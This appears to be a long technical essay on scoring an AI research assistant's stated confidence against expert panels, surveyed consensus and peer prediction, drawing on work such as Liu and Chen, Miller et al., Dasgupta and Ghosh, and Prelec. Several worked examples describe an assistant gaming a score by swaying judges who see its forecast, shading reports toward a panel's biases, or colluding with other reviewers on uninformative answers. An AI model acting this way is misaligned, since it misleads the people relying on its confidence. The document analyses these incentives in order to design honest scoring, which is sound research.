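Oesterheld and colleagues also consider forecasters that aim for performative stability rather than directly for the best expected score. A report is performatively stable if no other report would have a better expected score when the outcomes it led to are treated as given. They show that such forecasters report fixed points. In the worked case, if an assistant reports 90% for many similar projects, about 74% of them succeed. If its developer retrains it to match those results, it will report 74% for the next set, of which 64% will succeed. With further retraining, its reports will fall to 64%, then 59%, and so on towards 50%. Training the assistant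 to match past records therefore moves it towards the honest report, whereas training it to seek the best Brier score on its future forecasts rewards it for reporting 0% or 100%. The retraining needs results from projects at every rating, so a laboratory that drops its low-rated projects would still have to run some of them at random.

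## Can later agreement among experts serve as the answer key?

Scorers can use later expert agreement to assess claims that no single event or test would settle. Suppose an assistant is 90% confident that experiments on model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted faults, show how the same faults behave when they arise by accident. If most specialists agree on an answer in five years, a scorer can mark the assistant's claim against it. The score then measures how well the assistant predicts the specialists' views, which is close to measuring its accuracy only if the specialists are usually right.

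### The procedure

1. The assistant states its probability, and the scorer stores it with the date and the exact wording of the claim.
2. On the same day, she fixes who will judge, for example ten researchers drawn at random from those who have published on the subject in the three years before the verdict.
3. She sets the date of the verdict and the question the judges will answer.
4. She defines agreement, for example eight votes out of ten, and decides what to do if the panel falls short of it.
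5. The judges vote without seeing the forecast, and she calculates the Brier score from their verdict.

If the scorer chose the judges afterwards, she could pick people likely to agree with the assistant. Even a neutral rule can bias the panel. For example, a panel of recent authors will lean towards model organisms, because researchers who decided the method was useless will mostly have moved to other subjects.

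The assistant's best report depends on how the scorer treats claims the panel doesn't agree on. Suppose the assistant expects a 50% chance that the panel will agree the claim is true, 10% that it will agree the claim is false, and 40% that it won't agree. If the scorer drops claims without agreement, the best report is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If the scorer counts them as not endorsed, it is 50%. Readers need to know the rule to interpret the reported confidence.

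Early agreement among experts may reflect a fashion. Waiting longer probably gives a more reliable verdict, but by then the developer will have replaced the assistant, and its record may be a poor guide to its successor's performance.

### Keeping the judges from seeing the forecast

A forecast that reaches the judges can influence their verdict. Suppose an assistant has no idea how a panel will vote, but a quarter of panels simply vote for whichever side its forecast favours. If the assistant says 62.5%, the panel will endorse the claim with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the expected Brier score is 0.23 instead of the 0.25 for saying 50%. Saying 37.5% works equally well, so the assistant can improve its expected score by picking a side at random.

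The scorer can keep the forecasts from the judges by having a third party hold them until after the vote. It is much harder to keep the judges from learning the assistant's opinion in other ways. A specialist who uses the same assistant every day may have asked it about model organisms, or read papers that it helped to write. The scorer can ask the judges to vote before they discuss the claim and to report whether they consulted an AI system about it. She can also show the forecast to some panels, chosen at random, and compare their votes with those of the other panels. This would show how much seeing the forecast changes a panel's votes, but not how much years of earlier conversations with the assistant have influenced the judges.

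### Testing a model on old disputes

A scorer who doesn't want to wait can use disputes that experts have already resolved. She trains a model only on text from before the consensus formed, asks it for probabilities, and scores them against the experts' current view. For example, national guidelines once recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, until a large trial published in 2009 found that they didn't work. Training text that ended in 2008 would include the guidelines but not the trial.

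Wen and colleagues also split their pairs of research ideas by date, but they used benchmark results as the answer key, so their test doesn't show that a model can predict what experts will come to believe. Results from tests against expert consensus are hard to find.

This test has the same weaknesses as other backtests. Hindsight is a particular problem in choosing the disputes, because people remember the upsets. If the early majority was wrong in most of the chosen disputes, a model that always bets against the majority will score well without understanding any of them. The set also leaves out disputes that never ended, which may be the ones most like today's open questions. Removing recent text also leaves less to train on, so a poor result may only show that the model is weak.

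### Forecasting the panel instead of the truth

Suppose a panel's verdict matches the truth 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. An assistant that is 90% confident in the claim should expect the panel to endorse it with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Its best report is therefore 74%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.218 for reporting 90%. Even an assistant that is certain of the claim would score best by reporting 80%, so with this panel the best report is always between 20% and 80%.

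Whether 74% is an honest report depends on what the scorer asked. If she asked for the chance that the claim is true, the assistant has misstated its confidence to score better. If she asked for the chance that the panel will endorse the claim, 74% is its actual estimate. She should ask about the panel, since she will score the answer against the panel's verdict.

A user who knows that the panel is 80% accurate can convert 74% back into 90% by subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6. The conversion magnifies errors, though. If the assistant had said 70% instead of 74%, the result would have been 83%.

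Panels can also err more in one direction. Suppose specialists in model organisms endorse 95% of the true claims about their method and 40% of the false ones. An assistant that gives such a claim a 30% chance of being true should report 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4, or about 57%, to get the best expected score. It would report mild support for a claim it doubts because it expects the specialists to be too generous to their own method.

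### Correcting the score for the panel's errors

If the scorer knows how often the panel errs, she can change the scoring rule so that 90% becomes the best report again. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) adapts this method from machine learning, where researchers use it to train models on data with wrong labels.

Let S₁ be the ordinary Brier score the report would get if the claim were true, and S₀ the score if it were false. Let e₁ be the chance that the panel rejects a true claim, and e₀ the chance that it endorses a false one. The corrected score is

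[(1 − e₀) × S₁ − e₁ × S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the panel endorses the claim, and

[(1 − e₁) × S₀ − e₀ × S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the panel rejects it.

With an 80% accurate panel, both error rates are 0.2 and the denominator is 0.6. For a report of 90%, S₁ is 0.01 and S₀ is 0.81, so the corrected score is (0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.81) / 0.6 = −0.257 if the panel endorses the claim and 1.077 if it rejects it. If the claim is true, the panel endorses it 80% of the time and the corrected score averages 0.01, while if the claim is false, the average is 0.81. These averages equal the scores the report would receive if it were scored against the truth.

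| Report | Ordinary score if the panel endorses | Ordinary score if the panel rejects | Expected ordinary score | Corrected score if the panel endorses | Corrected score if the panel rejects | Expected corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 0.068 | 0.548 | 0.192 | −0.092 | 0.708 | 0.116 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.218 | −0.257 | 1.077 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.260 | −0.333 | 1.333 | 0.100 |

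The expected scores are those of an assistant that is 90% confident. The ordinary score favours 74% and the corrected score favours 90%.

The correction makes each score much noisier, because with a panel that is right 80% of the time, a single verdict can move the score by up to 1.67 instead of 1. Distinguishing a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who says 60% then takes about 1,620 questions, compared with 520 when events settle them. If the panel is right 60% of the time, it takes about 15,400. If the panel is right half the time, the denominator is zero and the correction can't be computed.

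The formula also assumes that the panel's mistakes are independent of the assistant's. An assistant that learned from the specialists' own papers may make the same mistakes they do, and the correction can't remove the credit it gets for them. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* describes skin images that both neural networks and dermatologists consistently misclassified. One version of kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, fell from 0.61 on ordinary images to 0.08 on these. The images were selected for being hard, so the size of the drop may not be typical, but it shows that a panel's error rate can vary greatly between questions, whereas the formula uses a single rate for all of them.

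### Finding the panel's error rate

The simplest way to estimate the panel's error rate is to mix in claims whose answers the scorer already knows. If the panel judges 100 of these and gets 80 right, its accuracy is probably between 72% and 88%.

That range is too wide for the correction to work well. Suppose the panel errs 20% of the time. If the scorer assumes 25%, an assistant that is 90% confident gets its best expected score by reporting 98%. If she assumes 30%, its best report is 100%, and if she assumes 10%, its best report is 80%. Overestimating the panel's error rate therefore rewards exaggeration, and underestimating it rewards excessive caution. The check claims may also be easier than the open ones, which would make the panel look too reliable.

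Liu and Chen estimate judges' error rates from how often the judges agree, without known answers. Suppose three judges vote on every claim. Each endorses 56% of the claims, any two both endorse 40%, and all three endorse 31.04%. If the judges err independently and at the same rate on every claim, only two explanations fit. Either 60% of the claims are true and each judge is right 80% of the time, or 40% are true and each judge is wrong 80% of the time. The scorer can choose between them if she knows whether most claims are true.

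The method's weak point is its assumption that judges err independently. Suppose the prevailing view in a field is wrong on 10% of claims, and each judge votes with the prevailing view 87.5% of the time. Each judge is then right 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 80% of the time. But the judges' agreement reveals only how often they depart from the prevailing view, so the estimated error rate is 12.5% instead of 20%. Using that estimate, the best report for a claim the assistant considers 90% likely to be true is 82%, which is the assistant's probability that the prevailing view will endorse it. The correction accounts for the judges' individual errors but not the ones they share. A larger panel doesn't help, because the majority still can't be right more than about 90% of the time.

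Liu and Chen's tests are consistent with this. They compared estimated and true error rates on seven sets of human answers about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The estimates were often close, and they correctly showed that people were wrong more than half the time on one type of art-price question. But most estimates were below the true rate and none was above it. For skin lesions, the true error rates on the two types of case were 29% and 43%, while the estimates were 13% and 29%. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, although other violations of the assumptions might too.

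The scores were more reliable than the error rates. In a forecasting competition with more than 1,000 participants and over 100 political events, scores calculated without the outcomes came close to the participants' real Brier scores. *Replication Markets* (2020) applied the method to people's confidence in scientific claims, which are closer to what a research assistant judges. It concluded that little could be said about whether the method had found the best experts, because it was not known which claims were true.

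### How often experts have been overturned

A field's history might also show how often its experts are wrong. Medicine has the best records, because researchers sometimes run trials of treatments that doctors already use. A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser one.

*A decade of reversal* (2013) covers ten years of articles in one leading journal. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it and the rest were inconclusive. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019), Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomized trials. They report this as 13% of all the trials, but the share is 24% if the 1,373 trials of new treatments are excluded. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional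 analysis* reports a lower rate for cancer treatment.

| Review | Journals and years | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | One leading medical journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three leading medical journals, 2003–2017 (one of them from 2011) | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

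These percentages don't measure how much of medical consensus is wrong. Researchers seldom pay for a trial of a practice that nobody doubts, so the tested practices were probably more likely to be wrong than the rest. Editors may also prefer surprising results, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that editorial decisions could have affected their list. Both effects would make reversals look more common than they are. But the counts also leave out bad practices that nobody has tested.

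Some of the practices weren't really matters of consensus, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they could show that anyone used it outside a trial. Some reversals may also be mistaken. The team dropped 19 of its 415 candidate reversals because systematic reviews, which pool the evidence from many studies, contradicted them. Reviews confirmed 209 of the remaining 396, were inconclusive on 109, and didn't exist for 78. The cancer review could confirm only 20 of its 64.

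Even a perfect count of reversals wouldn't give the error rates that the corrected score needs. It would show what share of endorsed claims are false, whereas e₀ is the share of false claims that experts endorse. Converting one to the other requires knowing what share of all the claims are true and what share experts endorsed. The reviews also provide little information about e₁, because they don't list good treatments that experts wrongly rejected.

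A scorer can find a minimum error rate for her panels by asking for a second verdict on the same claims some years after the first. When the two verdicts on a claim differ, one must be wrong, so if 10% of verdicts change, the average error rate of the two panels is at least 5%. It may be much higher, since both panels can make the same mistake, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that doctors give up disproved practices slowly and reluctantly.

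An error in expert consensus could last longer in AI alignment than in medicine. A trial can overturn a medical consensus because doctors agree on what the trial measures, such as deaths or blood clots. Alignment specialists who disagree about whether model organisms are informative may have no such test.

### When experts go on disagreeing

On some claims the experts never agree, and a majority vote discards how they were split. If seven of ten specialists endorse each claim in a set, a majority vote counts every claim as true. An assistant that correctly forecasts the split and says 70% each time then looks underconfident by 30 percentage points.

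Baan, Aziz and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). They used questions about whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier annotators had been divided on these questions, and each question had 100 new human answers. A forecaster that perfectly predicted how those answers split got an expected calibration error of 0.25 against the majority vote. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, got a better score of 0.14 despite being wrong about a quarter of the time.

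Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, a single adjustment that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. RoBERTa's calibration error fell to 0.03, near the ideal of zero, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human split fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. They also estimated what a good forecaster could realistically achieve by drawing two groups of 20 human answers to each question and treating each group as a forecaster of the full 100. The two groups had almost identical patterns of error, and the models were more than 150 times further from that pattern on the paper's measure.

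Baan and colleagues propose using this distance as the score. For a yes-or-no claim, it is the gap between the stated probability and the share of experts who say yes. They call this a proper scoring rule, which is right if the scorer knows the true share. With a single judge per claim, it becomes the unsquared penalty, which rewards false certainty. Squaring the gap fixes this for a panel of any size. If seven of ten experts endorse a claim, an assistant that says 70% then gets a penalty of zero, and one that says 100% gets 0.09.

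Diagnosis from photographs raises the same difficulty with higher stakes. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) separates uncertainty caused by unreliable labels from uncertainty caused by the limited information in the images, which even a perfect dermatologist couldn't overcome. More judges would reduce only the first. A companion paper, *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), used 1,949 cases and 419 possible skin conditions, which dermatologists had ranked by plausibility. Its classifier gives a set of conditions that is supposed to contain the right one a fixed share of the time. When Stutz and colleagues tuned the sets to contain the experts' top choice 72% of the time, the sets fell short by 10% on average when compared with the full range of expert opinion. Tuning to the top choice therefore made the classifier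 overconfident about what dermatologists as a group would say.

Most datasets record only the majority's answer. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) tests a way to adjust a classifier's confidence without the individual votes. On skin images, the method cut one model's calibration error from 18.7% to 9.3%, but another's only from 17.0% to 15.5%. The nine dermatologists per image were simulated, and their disagreement depended on the type of condition, not the particular image. The result shows that the method can partly recover a simple pattern of disagreement, but disagreement among real dermatologists may be less predictable.

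Scoring confidence against the spread of expert answers treats it as a prediction of how many experts will agree. An assistant may be 95% confident that a claim is true and also expect only 70% of specialists to accept it. Only the 70% can be scored against the experts' answers.

Expertise is also harder to recognise when opinion is divided. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the answer key is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If specialists are split evenly on a claim, a different panel could easily produce the opposite majority, and knowing more about model organisms would not help an assistant predict this panel's majority.

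### Predicting what people would conclude after more thought

Instead of waiting years for a consensus, a scorer could pay a specialist to study a claim for a week and use her conclusion as the answer key, but this is too expensive for thousands of claims. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce the cost by using people's quick judgments to predict their slow ones. They saw this as relevant to AI safety because one proposal for aligning advanced systems is to have them decide as a person would after careful thought.

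The researchers collected about 25,000 probability judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In the first, people compared quantities without looking them up, for example judging whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the second, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, using a search engine. On the first task, people answered within 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise their answer and three more minutes to revise it again. On the second, they had 30 seconds, then 90 more, then another six minutes.

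The researchers tested how well various algorithms could predict the final judgments, measured by squared error.

| Method | Political statements | Comparing quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best algorithm, trained with all the other slow judgments | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| The same algorithm, with 97% of the slow judgments removed from training | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| Predict that everyone is certain of the correct answer | 0.242 | 0.216 |
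| Predict the average judgment for true or for false claims | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The fourth row shows how much forecasting people's answers differs from knowing the truth. A forecaster who knew every correct answer, and expected people to reach it with full confidence, did much worse than one who always predicted 50%. On the quantities, other people's judgments of the same question predicted a person's final answer better than the truth did.

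Removing almost all the slow judgments did little harm on the political statements, but this is weak evidence for relying on quick judgments, because the algorithm was only slightly better than always predicting 50% to begin with. Evans and colleagues considered the dataset a failure. The slow judgments weren't different enough from the quick ones, and the differences between people were hard to separate from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms also couldn't learn much from the wording. The best algorithm ignored the wording and relied on how other people had answered the same question, so it would be useless for a claim that nobody has judged.

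Today's language models read questions far better than the algorithms of 2018, so the wording should no longer be an obstacle. They wouldn't fix the other two problems, which came from the tasks and from how little data each person supplied. Evans and colleagues recommended many more judgments per person and harder tasks, on which extra time steadily improves the answer. They had started a third task in which researchers rated how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work. This task came closest to what a research assistant would need to predict, but the volunteers didn't provide enough ratings to analyse.

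## How can answers be scored against other answers?

When no future event will settle a claim and there is no trusted panel to judge it, a scorer can ask several reviewers, either specialists or AI assistants, and score each one by what the others report. Nobody ever has to know the truth, so the method could apply even to claims that experts have no agreed way of settling. But simply rewarding reviewers for agreeing gives them a reason to misreport their views.

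### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose reviewers are judging the claim that a new training method will keep much stronger models honest. Most claims like it are false, and everyone starts by giving it a 10% chance of being true. Each reviewer then studies the evidence and gets a reading of "true" or "false" that is right 80% of the time. The scorer pays a reviewer one dollar if her report matches that of a colleague who worked separately.

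Consider a reviewer whose reading is "true". Among 100 claims of this kind, she would read "true" on 8 of the 10 true ones and, by mistake, on 18 of the 90 false ones. The claim in front of her therefore has a chance of 8/26, or 30.8%, of being true, and the chance that her colleague also reads "true" is

0.308 × 0.8 + 0.692 × 0.2 = 0.385

If her colleague reports honestly, a reviewer whose reading is "true" will earn 38 cents on average by reporting "true" and 62 cents by reporting "false". A reviewer whose reading is "false" expects her colleague to agree 78% of the time, so she also reports "false". The scorer therefore receives only "false" reports about claims of this kind and pays the full dollar each time.

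*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on the auction site eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be happy, so she will hide the bad experience if the site pays her for agreeing with the next buyer. Paying for agreement does work when neither answer is very unlikely beforehand. With readings that are right 80% of the time, honest answers earn more as long as the claim's probability before any reading is between 20% and 80%.

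### Turning a report into a prediction

Miller et al.'s solution, the peer-prediction method, uses each reviewer's report to predict her colleague's report and scores that prediction with a proper scoring rule. If the reviewer reports "true", the scorer calculates a 38.5% chance that her colleague will report "true". If she reports "false", that chance is 21.6%. Once the colleague has reported, the scorer calculates the prediction's Brier score.

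| Her report | Predicted chance that her colleague reports "true" | Brier score if the colleague reports "true" | Brier score if the colleague reports "false" | Expected score if she read "true" | Expected score if she read "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 38.5% | 0.379 | 0.148 | 0.237 | 0.198 |
| "False" | 21.6% | 0.614 | 0.047 | 0.265 | 0.169 |

Lower scores are better, so the reviewer does best by reporting what she read in both cases. Lying raises her score by 0.028, the square of the gap between the two predictions. She doesn't have to do these calculations, but she has to trust the scorer to do them correctly.

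The method can score a stated probability in the same way. If an assistant gives the claim a chance of q, the scorer predicts that the colleague will report "true" with probability 0.2 + 0.6q, the conversion a forecaster would use for a panel that is right 80% of the time. An assistant that believes the chance is 31% and reports it expects a score of 0.237. If it reports 50% instead, it expects 0.250, which is worse by 0.013. The same exaggeration would worsen its expected score by 0.037 if it were scored against the truth, so scoring against a colleague gives it only about a third as much incentive to be honest.

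The incentive to study the evidence is even weaker. A reviewer who reports "false" without looking at the evidence expects a score of 0.194, while one who studies it and reports honestly expects 0.187. Miller and colleagues point out that the scorer can multiply every payment by the same number without changing the incentive to be honest, and that a large enough number can cover the cost of the work or outweigh a conflict of interest. If a review takes $10 of someone's time, the multiplier here has to be about $1,360 per point. Payment for a single review would then vary by up to about $770, mostly because of luck.

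### What the scorer and the reviewers must have in common

To calculate the predictions of 38.5% and 21.6%, the scorer has to know the claim's starting chance and the reviewers' accuracy. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past ratings. That is practical for films and restaurants, where a site may have thousands of ratings, but nobody has a comparable history of ratings for claims about much stronger AI models.

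The reviewers must also start with the same probability for the claim as the scorer, an assumption known as a common prior. Small differences do no harm when the only reports are "true" and "false". A reviewer does best by reporting "true" whenever she thinks her colleague is more than 30% likely to do so, which is the midpoint of the two predictions. She will be honest if her starting probability was between about 5% and 45%. But a reviewer who started at 50% will report "true" even after reading "false", because she still expects her colleague to report "true" 32% of the time. A reviewer who started at 3% will always report "false". Alignment researchers could easily disagree by this much. Miller and colleagues propose asking each reviewer for her starting probability before she sees the evidence and using it in her predictions.

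The readings must also be independent given the truth, meaning that one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more likely. This fails when a reviewer knows something extra about a colleague. Suppose an assistant reads the evidence as "true" but knows that its colleague belongs to a school that dismisses such methods, and so gives him a 15% chance of reporting "true". The assistant then does best by reporting "false". Miller and colleagues compare this to the economist Canice Prendergast's model of "Yes Men", employees who have their own opinion and some idea of the boss's. No scoring rule can elicit only the employee's own opinion. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing questions for which such extra knowledge is useless, for example by asking a mixed panel to give a separate judgment of a proposal from each discipline's viewpoint. This would be hard to arrange for an assistant that has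 learned from the other reviewers' own papers.

Finally, a reviewer's reading has to help predict her colleague's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes three ways of using AI agents for research in economic theory. In one of them, the agents tried to design a peer-prediction scheme that would make people grade performance honestly, but the internal reviewer rejected the attempt. The paper explains that if the figure used to score someone is unrelated to what she observed, giving the same answer every time scores at least as well as answering honestly.

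### Stable outcomes in which everyone gives the same answer

Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer can do better by changing only her own behaviour. But there can be other equilibria. If a reviewer's colleagues always report "false", she should too. This takes no work, and everyone then gets a Brier score of 0.047, much better than the 0.187 that honest reviewers average (lower is better). Always reporting "true" is also an equilibrium, although it scores 0.379.

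Miller and colleagues suggest partial protections against reviewers who collude. The scorer can wait until the reports are in, then randomly choose which other reviewer each one is scored against. She can also send an outside expert to check suspicious patterns. Finally, she can make each reviewer pay for another's reward, so that the payments add up to zero and the group can't make money by colluding. But colluding reviewers still save the effort of reading the evidence, and as a group they lose no money.

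*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) works out every stable outcome when there are two possible readings. With a slight change to the method, honest reporting can be rewarded more than any other outcome, including those where the reports carry no information. A scorer with six reviewers could get this effect by adding 0.25 to a reviewer's Brier score whenever her five colleagues all give the same answer. Five honest colleagues will agree about 33% of the time, so the average honest score rises to 0.269, while reviewers who always report "false" now get a worse score of 0.297. The penalty doesn't depend on the reviewer's own report, so it gives her no new reason to lie. Honesty becomes the most attractive outcome for the group, but reviewers who are used to reporting "false" could still keep doing so, because none of them gains by changing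 alone.

### Using many questions at once

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) removes the reward for uninformative answers by asking reviewers about many claims. Its method rewards a reviewer for agreeing with a colleague on the same claim and subtracts an estimate of how often the two would agree without assessing the claims. In a simple version, a reviewer gains one point if her answer matches her colleague's answer to the same claim and loses one point if it matches his answer to a different, randomly chosen claim.

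In the running example, honest reviewers report "true" 26% of the time. A reviewer who judges a claim true expects her colleague to report "true" 38.5% of the time on the same claim and 26% of the time on another claim. Reporting "true" therefore scores the difference, 0.125 on average, and reporting "false" loses the same amount. A reviewer who judges a claim false expects to gain 0.044 by reporting "false" and lose 0.044 by reporting "true". Someone who always says "false" averages zero, because she matches her colleague equally often on the same claim and on a different one. The scorer doesn't need to know that 10% of claims are true or that reviewers are 80% accurate, because the colleague's answers on other claims provide the comparison.

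The claims have to be alike for this to work. Suppose half of them come from a group in which 10% are true and half from a group in which 90% are true, and reviewers can tell the groups apart by title. Two reviewers who read only the titles will always agree on a shared claim but will agree only half the time on different claims, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Honest reviewers score 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. A reviewer can also gain by lying when her colleague is honest. If she reads "true" on a claim from the mostly false group, she expects her colleague to say "true" 38.5% of the time on that claim and 50% of the time on others, so she does better to report "false". The scorer could treat the two groups separately, but only if she notices every cue that the reviewers can see.

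Later researchers extended the approach to multiple-choice questions. A 2016 method by Victor Shnayder and colleagues counts two different answers as a match if they occur together more often on the same claim than on different claims. For example, reviewers who answer "works fully" and "works partly" may be responding to the same good evidence, so treating them as simply disagreeing would be a mistake. Zheng, Yu and Chen note in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) that this method requires the scorer to know something about how reviewers' readings correlate.

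### Scoring what one answer reveals about another

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck view these methods as rewarding mutual information, which measures how much one person's answer reveals about another's. The scorer divides how often a pair of answers occurs on the same claim by how often it would occur if the answers were unrelated, then takes the natural logarithm of the result.

| The two reviewers' answers | Frequency on the same claim | Frequency on different claims | Score for each reviewer |
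|---|---|---|---|
| Both "true" | 10% | 6.8% | 0.39 |
| Both "false" | 58% | 54.8% | 0.06 |
| One of each | 32% | 38.5% | −0.18 |

Agreeing on the unexpected answer therefore earns a score more than six times as high as agreeing on the expected one. The average score is 0.0135, which is the mutual information between the two reviewers' answers. A reviewer can't raise this average by distorting her answers. For example, if she reverses a random quarter of them, it falls to 0.003.

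The scorer has to calculate the frequencies from the reviewers' reports. If she fixes the table in advance, reviewers who always say "false" will earn 0.06 every time, over four times the average honest score. If she uses their actual reports, both will say "false" 100% of the time, on the same claim and on different ones, so they will score zero. But estimating the frequencies takes a lot of data. Schoenebeck and Yu, in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, use pairs of reports on common and on distinct tasks, and note that no estimate of mutual information is free of bias. In the running example, a scorer would need nearly 300 shared claims to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the two reviewers' answers are related.

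Kong and Schoenebeck also apply the idea to stated probabilities. If two forecasters with independent evidence give a claim probabilities a and b, and p is the base rate, each of them scores

ln[ab/p + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(1 − p)]

With a base rate of 10%, two forecasters who both say 31% score 0.39, the same as two reviewers who both report "true". An assistant that holds 31% expects to score 0.037 on average if it reports 31% and 0.010 if it reports 50%. The scorer needs to know the base rate but not how accurate the forecasters are. However, if she fixes the base rate at 10% and two assistants both say 100% about every claim, each scores ln 10, or 2.30, which is 170 times the average for honest reports. Calculating the base rate from the assistants' forecasts reduces that score to zero.

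*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models that answer in ordinary text. A separate model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The expert earns a logarithmic score for its own predictions, which rewards accurate ones. If all the models share a prior, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff.

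Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method, since different developers may train models on different data. They prove that a slightly modified version works approximately without it if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same varied population. If the scores in the table above are the largest possible, and no two priors differ by more than a factor of two on any answer, their formula gives about 1,000 participants and 1,000 experts as enough to be 95% sure that nobody can gain more than 0.07 by lying. That is about what someone who reads "true" loses by lying. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not the minimum.

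### What no payment rule can detect

Zheng and colleagues prove limits on all such methods. The simplest arises when every reviewer swaps "true" and "false". The answers remain just as informative, and the group earns the same score under both Dasgupta and Ghosh's method and the mutual-information method. Under the mutual-information method, a reviewer's score doesn't fall even if she is the only one who swaps.

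The scorer can sometimes use outside knowledge to spot a swap. If most claims of a certain kind are false but reviewers say "true" about 74% of them, the reviewers have probably swapped their answers. When half of the claims are true, swapped reports look exactly like honest ones. Zheng and colleagues generalize this point. If the scorer can't tell from the pattern of reports which label belongs to which reading, no payment rule will make honesty strictly better than every alternative.

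They also find an exact condition for methods that score each answer separately, which include all the known methods that make honesty strictly best. For yes-or-no readings, any such payment rule sets a cutoff, and a reviewer reports "true" if she thinks her colleague's chance of reporting "true" is above that cutoff. The cutoff is 30% in Miller and colleagues' method and 26% in Dasgupta and Ghosh's, where it equals the colleague's overall rate of reporting "true". For every set of probabilities the scorer considers possible, the cutoff has to fall between the reviewer's two possible beliefs (21.6% and 38.5% in this example). The numbers that define the cutoff must also change linearly with the colleague's overall rate. A scorer who knows very little may therefore be unable to find a rule that works.

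Suppose an alignment method could fail, work partly or work fully, and a researcher wants to know only the chance that it works at least partly. If she has two reviewers with independent evidence and is unsure of the underlying probabilities, no rule that scores each answer separately can reward an honest answer to that question alone. She has to ask the reviewers for the probabilities of all three outcomes.

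### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec published a method in 2004 that needs only one question and doesn't require the scorer to know the prior. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Her answer then scores

ln(share who gave that answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Suppose 30% of respondents say "yes" and everyone predicted 20%. Each "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and each "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A further term rewards accurate predictions. In this case everyone loses the same amount for having predicted 20%:

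0.3 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 × ln(0.8/0.7) = −0.03

The average score for the answers is 0.3 × 0.41 − 0.7 × 0.13, or about 0.03. The total over all respondents is zero, so one respondent can gain only if others lose.

A reviewer expects to score higher by answering honestly because her own opinion is evidence of how common that opinion is. A reviewer whose own reading is "true" expects 38.5% of her colleagues to say "true", while one whose reading is "false" expects 21.6% to say it. Each therefore expects her own answer to be more common than the group predicts. In a very large group of honest reviewers, the first expects to score 0.13 by saying "true" and −0.31 by saying "false". The second expects to score 0.04 by saying "false" and −0.17 by saying "true".

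Prelec's method still assumes that respondents share a common prior and that their readings are independent once the truth is fixed. Its original form also needs a large group, although Witkowski and Parkes proposed a version for small groups in 2012. The method also has stable outcomes in which the answers reveal nothing. If everyone says "false" and predicts that everyone will, all the scores are zero, which is also the average total for honest respondents.

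### The surprisingly popular answer

MIT's research page *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists projects that apply Prelec's method to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnosis and forecasting. It also lists a 2017 paper in which Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy use the same two questions to choose an answer for the whole group. They pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people gave a different one. In the example above, that answer is "yes", although 70% said "no".

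Suppose the question is whether a published alignment experiment has a subtle flaw. If it does, 30% of specialists will spot it. If it doesn't, 10% will wrongly think they have found one. Most specialists would answer "no" either way. Specialists who understand these odds but don't know whether there is a flaw will predict that between 10% and 30% of answers will be "yes". The actual share will be above everyone's prediction if the flaw exists and below it if it doesn't. Choosing the answer that is more common than predicted therefore gives the right result in both cases, and a scorer could use that answer to mark an assistant's stated confidence.

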